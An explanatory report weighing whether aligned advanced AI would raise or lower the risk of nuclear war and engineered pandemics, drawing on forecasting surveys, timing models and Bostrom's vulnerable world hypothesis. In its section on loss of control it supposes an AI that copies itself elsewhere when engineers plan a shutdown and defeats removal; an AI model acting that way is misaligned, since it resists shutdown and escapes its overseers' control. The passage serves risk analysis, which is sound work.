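# Whether aligned advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of nuclear and biological catastrophe

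## What the question asks and what it assumes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the writing on AI's dangers concerns failure at this task, where a powerful system pursues a goal nobody gave it and people cannot stop it. This report assumes that alignment succeeds and asks whether advanced AI would then raise or lower the risk of nuclear war and pandemics, since the world would still have nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and people willing to use them.

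Some writers expect aligned AI to lower both risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development and giving leaders better information in a crisis. Others expect it to raise them, since it would also help attackers and could upset the balance between nuclear powers. A third group thinks the result depends mostly on institutions and on physical limits such as factory and laboratory capacity, rather than on AI itself. These writers disagree partly about facts, but also in good part because they use the same words for different questions.

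### What "aligned" means

In the plainest sense, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and authorized users intend. The intentions need not be good. If an air force intends to destroy a missile base, an aligned planning system will help it do so. An aligned system can also make mistakes, such as misreading a faulty sensor when a general wants accurate warning.

An AI with good values might refuse an order on moral grounds, even from someone with the authority to give orders. Whether that would make the world safer depends on whose idea of good the developers chose, and on whether any government would buy a system that might refuse orders in wartime.

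Developers and users can also want different things. A company may want its model to refuse all help with biological weapons, while a paying customer wants that help. Such refusals are among the safeguards a developer places around a model, along with monitoring and access limits. These safeguards carry out the developer's wishes and don't require the model to have a conscience. If a thief copies the model and removes them, it may then obey the thief.

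The word "unaligned" is no tidier. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) is a commentary on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Aird lists five problems that the book's phrase "unaligned AI" might cover:

- systems that do not even try to follow their operators' instructions or values;
- systems that try, and make catastrophic mistakes;
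- systems that successfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that serve the values humanity professes, which may differ from those it would hold on reflection;
- systems that do what their makers built them for and, as a by-product, destabilize something larger, such as nuclear strategy.

Making AI reliably obedient would prevent disobedience and many mistakes, but it would not stop malicious operators from misusing AI or keep AI from destabilizing nuclear strategy. Ord gave unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing existential catastrophe within a century, and Aird could not tell which of the five problems that figure includes. The risk in a world with aligned AI therefore cannot be calculated by subtracting that figure from the total risk.

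### Loss of control, misuse and structural risk

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, following the AI governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The most serious kind of accident is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people cannot correct them. For example, a system that runs a company's data centers might copy itself elsewhere when engineers plan to shut it down, then defeat every attempt to remove it.

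Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, a member of a doomsday sect might get a model to help make a pathogen.

Structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives and relations among actors, without malice or malfunction. Suppose two nuclear rivals each acquire AI systems that track missile launchers in satellite images, and both systems work perfectly. Each government now fears for its own launchers and keeps more of them ready to fire, which leaves less time to clear up a misunderstanding.

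Alignment, in the sense of obedience, acts directly only on loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from AI as a product of human intent and a competent model: the harm comes from the system succeeding at what someone asked. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, gives as a leading example an aligned AI that people use to wage a war of extinction. (Martin's "misuse" is broad. It takes in any disaster that stems from human decisions, including wars that nobody wanted.)

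Martin also draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to estimate the likelihood of various AI catastrophes. Based on median estimates, war, misuse and "other" scenarios made up around 40 percent of the probability, and forms of AI takeover made up the rest. That 40 percent is a large share for alignment to leave in place, but the evidence is weak because half of the 40 percent was assigned to "other" and respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

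Structural risks are often indirect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Their example is war between great powers, which may push states towards weapons they would otherwise have avoided.

### Safer than what?

The question "Would aligned AI make us safer?" omits the baseline, which could be misaligned AI or a world without advanced AI.

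Whether aligned advanced AI raises or lowers the risk can depend on whether it is compared with misaligned AI or with no advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear or biological catastrophe over some period is 5 percent if nobody builds advanced AI, 8 percent if the AI is aligned and 15 percent if it is misaligned. Alignment then cuts the risk almost by half, but the world with aligned AI is still more dangerous than the world without advanced AI. So a person who says that alignment reduces catastrophic risk and a person who says that even aligned AI increases it can both be right.

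A funder of alignment research needs to know how much lower the risk of nuclear and biological catastrophe would be with aligned advanced AI than with misaligned AI. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to compare the risk with aligned AI to the risk without advanced AI, and must also allow for the chance that alignment fails.

The answer may also depend on how capable the AI is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the researcher Seth Baum's definitions, in which near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment, while long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. It helps to split long-term AI further into AI that matches human experts and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The boundaries are rough, since a system can outperform every specialist in one field and make bad mistakes in another.

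Present systems mostly add to what existing organizations and individuals can do. Expert-level AI would in effect multiply the number of experts, for both attack and defense. Superintelligence might produce weapons or protections that nobody has imagined, and evidence from today's models is a poor guide to it. Martin similarly sorts weapons into stages, with AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks in the near term, autonomous drones and automated strategic command later, and advanced nuclear arms and orbital weapons later still. This order is a judgment, but it suggests that biological misuse could become pressing well before AI can greatly affect the nuclear balance.

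### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works when a state refrains from attacking because it expects devastating retaliation. The threat of retaliation is credible only if the victim would still have weapons after being attacked. The ability to survive an attack and retaliate is called a second-strike capability, and states protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos.

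When both sides have such forces, neither gains by striking first in a crisis. This condition is called crisis stability, and it can break down even if neither side wants a war. If one government comes to believe that its rival could destroy its missiles on the ground, it has a reason to fire them before they are lost. The rival can work this out, and so has a reason to attack sooner.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn nuclear forces of an attack and give them orders. It has to ensure that those forces can carry out a genuine launch order even under attack, and that they never launch without one. Measures that make it easier to carry out a genuine order, such as faster procedures or launch authority for more officers, also tend to make a launch without one more likely.

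*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. It distinguishes three ways a nuclear weapon might go off outside a test. In an accidental detonation, safeguards or procedures fail and the weapon explodes without direction from leaders. In an inadvertent detonation, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack, as might have happened after false alarms during the Cold War. A deliberate detonation follows a decision based on accurate information.

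The participants said how their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would change if they knew that a nuclear detonation or accident would happen by 2030. The median expert would quadruple the forecast for a deliberate detonation, triple it for an inadvertent one caused by a mistaken belief, and leave it unchanged for an accident.

The median respondent's forecast did not change at all when the question supposed that missile submarines would become easier to detect. This fits poorly with deterrence theory, because several states rely mainly on those submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A minority may have been more worried than the median shows, and the question looked only as far as 2030. Still, most of these respondents put far more weight on wars between nuclear-armed states and on new countries getting nuclear weapons.

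### Natural, accidental and deliberate epidemics

A biological catastrophe can begin when a pathogen passes naturally from animals to people, escapes by accident, or is deliberately released by a state or small group. In one accident in 2007, foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe, and a second leak followed two weeks after the laboratory got its license back.

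In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains why he rates engineered pandemics as a far greater threat to humanity's survival than natural ones. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1 percent chance of extinction each century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1 percent. There is no such record for engineered pathogens, and their makers may be aiming at mass death, whereas a natural pathogen kills only to the extent that killing helps it spread.

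The argument applies only to extinction. It is no reason to worry less about natural pandemics that kill vast numbers of people and then end, like the influenza of 1918, which killed some 3 to 6 percent of the world's people.

### How large the background risk is

Background risk (N above) is the yearly chance of nuclear or biological catastrophe without advanced AI. Nobody can measure it, so the published figures are judgments, and they cover different events and time periods.

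Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe by 2120, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That includes extinction and any collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists them as about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Ord thinks each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, which Aird considers too confident. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since the book. He also explained that the nuclear figure was so low because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

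The Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Participants exchanged arguments in teams. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports the nuclear results, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the biological ones. In the table, the 2045 forecast comes from the 2024 nuclear survey and the rest come from the tournament.

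| Outcome | By | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 3% | 0.8% |
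| An engineered pathogen causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| A natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 0.85% | 1% |
| A natural pathogen causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Spread evenly over 21 years, the forecasts to 2045 come to about 0.24 percent a year for the experts and 0.05 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts for the whole period varied widely, with the middle half running from 1 to 18.5 percent.

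Some of this spread comes from the lack of a track record. Tournament forecasters counted zero nuclear catastrophes in history if the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell below the threshold, and one or two in 77 years if any hostile use qualified. Some of them used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut, which implies that even after 77 years with no events, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3/77, or about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

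*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views. It is hard to say which group to believe, because the superforecasters earned their record on short-run questions, while the biological experts numbered only seven by the final survey and the organizers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk.

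Estimates of mass death and of extinction should be kept separate, because people disagree about them for different reasons. Experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity is about four times that of superforecasters, and their median for extinction is a hundred times higher. Dividing each group's extinction median by its mass-death median gives a rough comparison, which suggests that experts think about one such catastrophe in three would end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in eighty. For nuclear war, the main dispute about whether mass death would lead to extinction is over nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

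Which danger looks greater can depend on the outcome being measured. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons five times as likely as engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity, while Ord thought engineered pandemics some thirty times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential. Someone who expects AI to make nuclear war less likely and bioterrorism more likely could therefore conclude that AI lowers or raises the overall risk, depending on which outcome they count.

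Estimates are also harder to compare when some include smaller events. In 2005, a survey of 79 security experts for the US senator Richard Lugar produced a median of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years, and a single bomb would have counted as an attack. Williams and colleagues convert that to 2.2 percent a year, about twenty times the yearly rate that the tournament's nuclear experts gave for the death of a tenth of humanity.

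None of these figures is quite N. The tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so each participant had to guess what AI would do by 2100 and include that in the forecast. Nuclear forecasters listed the effect of transformative AI among their uncertainties, and Williams suggests that some biological experts may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen. Treating these medians as the risk without AI and then adding an effect of AI would therefore count part of that effect twice.

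## The case that aligned AI would lower these risks

The most ambitious version of this case concerns superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the earliest statements of it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that humanity will probably have to take the gamble of superintelligence at some point, so it matters which other dangerous technologies arrive before it. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which people could use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence came first, it could help people avoid that danger. Otherwise, they would have to survive nanotechnology unaided and then face superintelligence as well. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

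The same reasoning applies to engineered pathogens. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that a coming advance in biotechnology carries a 3 percent chance unless a superintelligence is there to help. The total risk is 10 percent if superintelligence comes first and 12.7 percent if the biotechnology does, because humanity then faces both risks.

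### What a superintelligence would have to do

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist, builds up as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to the question of when superintelligence should arrive. Its creation would cause a spike in risk, but if humanity survived and the system was aligned, total risk would then stop rising. McAleese holds that this is true by definition, because an aligned superintelligence is not itself a source of existential risk and is powerful enough to eliminate the others.

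To lower these risks in practice, an aligned AI must also be able to prevent wars and pandemics that governments cannot prevent themselves. Someone must direct it to that task, or it must take the task on because of its own values. Its protection must reach everyone, since a pathogen can spread from an unprotected country to the rest of the world, and two unprotected states can still fight a nuclear war.

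Bostrom (2003) expects a superintelligence to eliminate disease and to develop weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes gentler methods, such as advising leaders on the consequences of major decisions, helping to coordinate efforts to avoid war, and countering new bioweapons.

The case is easier to believe for biological risk than for nuclear risk. Health agencies already fight epidemics with vaccines and drugs, and a superintelligence could do the same work much faster. But nobody has ever disarmed a nuclear power against its will. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make this possible. If he is right, even a superintelligence would have to reduce the nuclear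 danger largely by helping governments reach agreements.

### The price of waiting

If an aligned superintelligence would end the danger of nuclear war and pandemics, each year without it has a price. But each year of waiting also gives researchers more time to make it safe. Let *r* be the yearly background risk, *a* the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people launch it now, and *b* the chance if they launch it after *T* years. The chances of avoiding catastrophe are then:

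- launching now: 1 − *a*
- waiting: (1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *b*)

Delaying advanced AI is safer when the delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the background risk that builds up in the meantime. For example, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 2 percent over 20 years, so a 20-year delay is safer only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 2 percentage points. The table shows the result for other rates, assuming an initial AI risk of 10 percent. All the figures are illustrative.

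| Yearly background risk | Total over 20 years | A 20-year delay pays if AI risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 18.2% | Never pays |

The realistic rate depends on which outcome one counts. Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe from nuclear war and pandemics, spread evenly over the century, come to about 0.035 percent a year, or 0.7 percent over 20 years. The nuclear experts in Williams and colleagues' study put the risk of a nuclear war killing more than 10 million people at 0.24 percent a year, which comes to 4.7 percent over 20 years. Using this higher figure means also counting every AI disaster that would kill that many people, which raises the AI risk in the comparison too.

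McAleese favors delaying superintelligence if the only other dangers are state risks, which accumulate over time. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimate, nuclear war adds about 0.001 percentage points of existential risk a year. On these figures, a year's delay reduces AI risk by a thousand times as much as it adds in nuclear risk, so nuclear war gives someone worried about extinction almost no reason to hurry.

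Biotechnology is a better reason to develop aligned AI quickly. McAleese regards other risky technologies, including synthetic biology, as the strongest argument for speed, because they might one day allow anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics averages only about 0.03 percent a year. But the average could mislead, because the risk might rise suddenly when some technique becomes cheap. A delay that lasted past that point would add far more risk than one that ended before it.

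*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom also judged the background risks low compared with the risk from AI. It records an objection by Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter". People have seen no sign of alien civilizations, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space must be very hard. If that step lies in our future, it is probably not an AI takeover, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then colonized space would be visible. Other dangers would then be greater than they look. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin, and that difficulty alone could explain why we see no other civilizations.

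McAleese's assumption that AI risk falls by one percentage point every year may also be wrong, because the last few points of risk may be much harder to remove than the first. Suppose instead that AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls each year by a twentieth of what remains. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting stops reducing total risk once AI risk falls to about 2 percent, after a little over 30 years. With a background risk of 0.5 percent a year, that point comes at about 9 percent, after only two years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concludes that an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

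In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers the question from the standpoint of people alive today and finds a much higher acceptable risk. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would stop aging and raise this to 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

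Almost all of that 97 percent comes from curing aging. If superintelligence only removed a 0.1 percent yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war or pandemic, the same formula would justify an AI risk of about 4 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also sets aside the interests of future generations, for whom extinction matters most. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not endorse this standpoint, all things considered.

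Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year would add up to about 1 percent over the extra decade. The delay would be worthwhile if ten more years of safety work cut the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point, a small reduction for anyone who puts that risk at 10 percent or more.

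### Help short of superintelligence

AI might also make the world safer well before it could remove any danger outright. For example, it might speed up vaccine development, improve warning of attacks, or address some of the reasons states go to war.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes an argument of this kind in "Racing Toward Clarity", an essay in the RAND volume. Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe because they cannot tell whether its preparations are defensive. AI makes this worse because governments can count a rival's missiles, but much of the rival's progress in AI is in private code and data. Kreps therefore thinks the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. During this period,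 everyone expects a powerful technology and nobody knows how close the others are. Kreps thinks it would be safer to get through it quickly and with enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress.

Kreps wants governments to use AGI, once it exists, for forecasting rather than for choosing targets. A government considering a blockade could ask how the other side's leaders and public would react, and might learn that what it meant as a limited signal would look like preparation for an invasion. Kreps considers a single AGI under the United Nations unrealistic and proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and voluntarily share testing methods and assumptions. Rivals could then arrive at similar forecasts even if their aims differed.

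Better forecasts could prevent wars that begin because both sides expect to win. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units to each, and each would lose 10 units in a war whether or not it won. If each puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects a net gain of 60 from fighting, and no division of the territory gives both 60. If both instead accept that the odds are 60 to 40, the stronger state needs at least 50 and the weaker one at least 30, which leaves room for a deal.

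Kreps's case for better forecasting is more convincing than the case for speed. The essay assumes that governments can observe things like published test results and how much computing power rivals use. But a state that discloses these things while its rival hides them may fall behind, as Kreps acknowledges, and a race makes hiding more attractive. Miles Brundage, who argues the opposite side in the same volume, thinks racing leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. The uncertainty may also continue after AGI arrives, because software would still be hard to count.

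A flawed assumption in a shared forecast could also mislead both sides at once if governments treat the forecast as neutral truth. Kreps mentions this problem too, and recommends that militaries test the systems early and agree on how to respond to known kinds of error.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list several more ways AGI could promote peace, before arguing that a race to build it would be dangerous. For example, AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see military secrets, but an AI system inside a weapons plant could check whether the number of warheads is within the agreed limit, report only the result and delete everything else.

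Both governments would have to trust an AI inspector, and alignment with its developer would not be enough. If a system reliably does what Washington wants, Moscow has good reason to keep it out of Russian weapons plants. The two governments would need to build the system together, or at least test it together and make sure nobody changed it afterwards. A system that finds missile launchers in order to count them could also help an attacker destroy them.

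AGI might also help states make promises that they cannot later break. A declining state may prefer war now to a worse bargain in ten years, even if both sides have accurate information, because it cannot trust its rising rival to keep to today's terms. To reassure it, the rising state might place money or essential supplies under the control of a jointly built AI system, which would hand them to the declining state if the rising state broke the agreement. Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, for the idea of binding commitments. They note that such commitments would also create new opportunities for coercion. A state could bind itself to carry out a threat, and nobody could then call off the retaliation if the threat rested on a mistake.

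Finally, aligned AI might give states less to fight over. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless there is a collective decision to slow down. If that progress made energy and food cheap, it would remove some causes of conflict. It would do less to settle disputes over who governs a territory, the kind most likely to bring nuclear powers into conflict. Rapid growth could even raise the risk of war for a time, because it would probably benefit some countries more than others, and analysts have long regarded such shifts in power as a cause of war.

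### Who directs the AI and who accepts its protection

The superintelligence in Bostrom's 2003 paper has philanthropic values and would try to protect everyone. Building such a system requires giving it good values as well as making it obedient. Bostrom warned that its makers might instead build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. McAleese claims that an aligned superintelligence is not a source of existential risk, but this claim is hard to apply to a system whose owners could order it to fight a war.

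Even a self-interested government with an obedient superintelligence would have good reason to stop pandemics abroad, because pathogens cross borders. It would have less reason to protect its nuclear rivals from attack. It might prefer to protect its own cities and keep the ability to threaten its rivals' cities.

China might also refuse protection by an American AI system, or the United States by a Chinese one, because accepting could mean letting the system monitor the country's laboratories and missile forces. A state with a decisive lead in AI could try to impose this monitoring, but its rivals would still have nuclear weapons while it built that lead and might attack before it finished. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance between the United States and China as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

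If aligned AI would give only partial protection, there is less reason to hurry. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and aligned AI would remove only half of it, because some states stay outside the arrangement. A 20-year delay would then add about one percentage point to the total risk, instead of the two it would add if aligned AI removed all of the background risk.

### The years before it is strong enough

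The timing calculation holds background risk constant until superintelligence arrives, but somewhat less capable AI could raise that risk. Bostrom suggests specialized systems might spread the ability to make new bioweapons, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a major war. Such systems might also bring medical advances, but clinical trials and production take time. Bostrom therefore thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall.

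How much risk a delay adds would then depend on when it happens. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year now and would be 1 percent a year once near-AGI systems are widespread. A ten-year delay now would add about 1 percentage point of risk, while a two-year delay then would add about 2 points.

Yet the later pause may also do more good, because once researchers have the actual system, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their safety work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year and much slower progress after that. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Doubling the death rate during the pause shortens its optimal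 length only modestly.

This plan works only if the leading developers can stop at that point. Bostrom warns that some parties to a pause agreement might cheat, work might move into secret military programs, and accusations of cheating might lead to conflict between countries. A developer that believes its rival is a few months behind will find it hard to spend a year on safety tests, and the rival has little reason to trust that the developer is only running tests.

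## The case that AI would raise these risks even if aligned

AI could raise these risks even if it always obeyed whoever controlled it. A system that helps a health ministry stop an epidemic could also help a sect start one, unless safeguards prevent it. AI could also produce new weapons faster than governments can agree on rules for them, and make rival states afraid to take the time to test what they have built.

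### More people able to do great harm

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

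Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments there could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate the materials, and some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

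The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when states' vital security interests are at stake;
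- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

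The hypothesis covers any technology. AI is relevant because expertise is one of the main barriers to building a weapon of mass destruction, and an obedient system with expert knowledge could partly replace years of training, though experiments have to test how far current models do so. Suppose, for illustration, that each person or group capable of a catastrophic attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making one in a given year. With *n* such actors, the yearly chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

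| Capable actors | Yearly risk if every attack succeeds | Yearly risk if one attack in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Nobody becomes more malicious as one reads down the table. The risk grows only because more people have the means.

The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds, that all actors are equally willing to attack, and that they decide independently. The last column shows how much the result depends on attacks succeeding. Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Both had far more money and people than a lone attacker would, but neither is believed to have possessed a nuclear weapon.

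Differences in willingness between people matter little if the average stays the same, but the average may change as the group grows. If 99,000 newcomers are each a tenth as willing as the first 1,000, the yearly risk is about 10 percent instead of 63, assuming every attempt succeeds. The average could also rise, because someone who learns from an AI model may lack the colleagues who might notice a dangerous obsession during ten years of laboratory work.

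Actors' decisions are not independent if the same events influence many of them at once. Suppose that all 100,000 actors are harmless in nine years out of ten, and ten times as dangerous as first assumed in the tenth. The average yearly chance of at least one attack falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, but the bad year would bring around ten attacks. A first attack might also lead police to prevent others, or it might inspire imitators. Bostrom expects imitators if the method is easy.

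The calculation already assumes that hardly anyone wants mass death, since 99,999 actors in 100,000 do nothing in any given year. The dispute is over whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or, say, 1 in 100 million, and historical evidence cannot settle it. If 10,000 people had been able to make such an attack in each of the past 30 years and none had, the yearly rate per person could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is the rate in the table.

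Making people less hateful might reduce this kind of risk only slightly. Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. If one attacker is enough to kill billions, reducing the number of willing attackers from a thousand to five hundred barely lowers the risk.

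Limiting access looks more promising. Bostrom proposes, for example, that a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that private buyers don't need their own synthesis machines. AI developers can also keep a dangerous model on their own servers and refuse some requests. But these limits work only if every sufficiently capable model has them and nobody steals a copy.

Bostrom thinks the general remedy for a technology that anyone could use to kill millions is surveillance close enough to catch people while they prepare. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI sorting the recordings and human officers reviewing suspicious ones. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. AI would therefore be part of the remedy as well as part of the danger, though the same devices would let a government crush all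 opposition. Bostrom does not recommend building them now. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that the claim that mass surveillance would be necessary applies to a case where a single malicious use could kill billions.

The many-actors argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a terrorist who learned the physics from AI would still need enriched uranium, which AI cannot supply. However, Bostrom warns against research that would make enrichment cheaper or easier to hide, and AI could speed up that research.

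### Decades of weapons research in a few years

Even if no terrorist gets hold of advanced AI, governments and companies will use it for research, and some of that research will produce weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century's worth of progress in a decade on a comparison of growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort will grow at roughly AI's pace.

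They estimate that a 10,000-fold increase in cognitive research effort over the decade would be enough, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their low projection is a ten-billion-fold increase in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. Even if that projection is far too high, the conclusion could still hold, unless physical experiments slow research much more than they assume.

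MacAskill and Moorhouse expect weapons such as new pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones, along with larger nuclear arsenals. The power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and automated factories could make another large increase affordable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but would be much more likely with arsenals many times larger. If arsenals grew that much, estimates of extinction risk based on current stockpiles would be too low.

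Institutions would not speed up to match. The paper illustrates this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

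The comparison is slightly misleading because faster research does not in itself shorten a crisis. It would put more strain on slow work such as treaties and regulation. Negotiators who take five years to agree on limits for a weapon now finish five years behind the technology, but if research moved ten times faster, they would finish the equivalent of fifty years behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay.

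They conclude that the yearly risk of global catastrophe would rise significantly for many years, but they do not argue that fast progress is worse than slow progress. Suppose that a century's worth of new technology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe at the normal pace, or about 0.1 percent a year. If the same technology arrives in a decade with the same total risk, the yearly risk rises to about 1 percent, but catastrophe is no more likely over that stretch of progress. Faster progress raises the total risk from new technology only if people handle each new weapon less well when they have less time. It may even lower the risk from dangers that build up each year, such as a nuclear war over an old border dispute, because fewer years pass.

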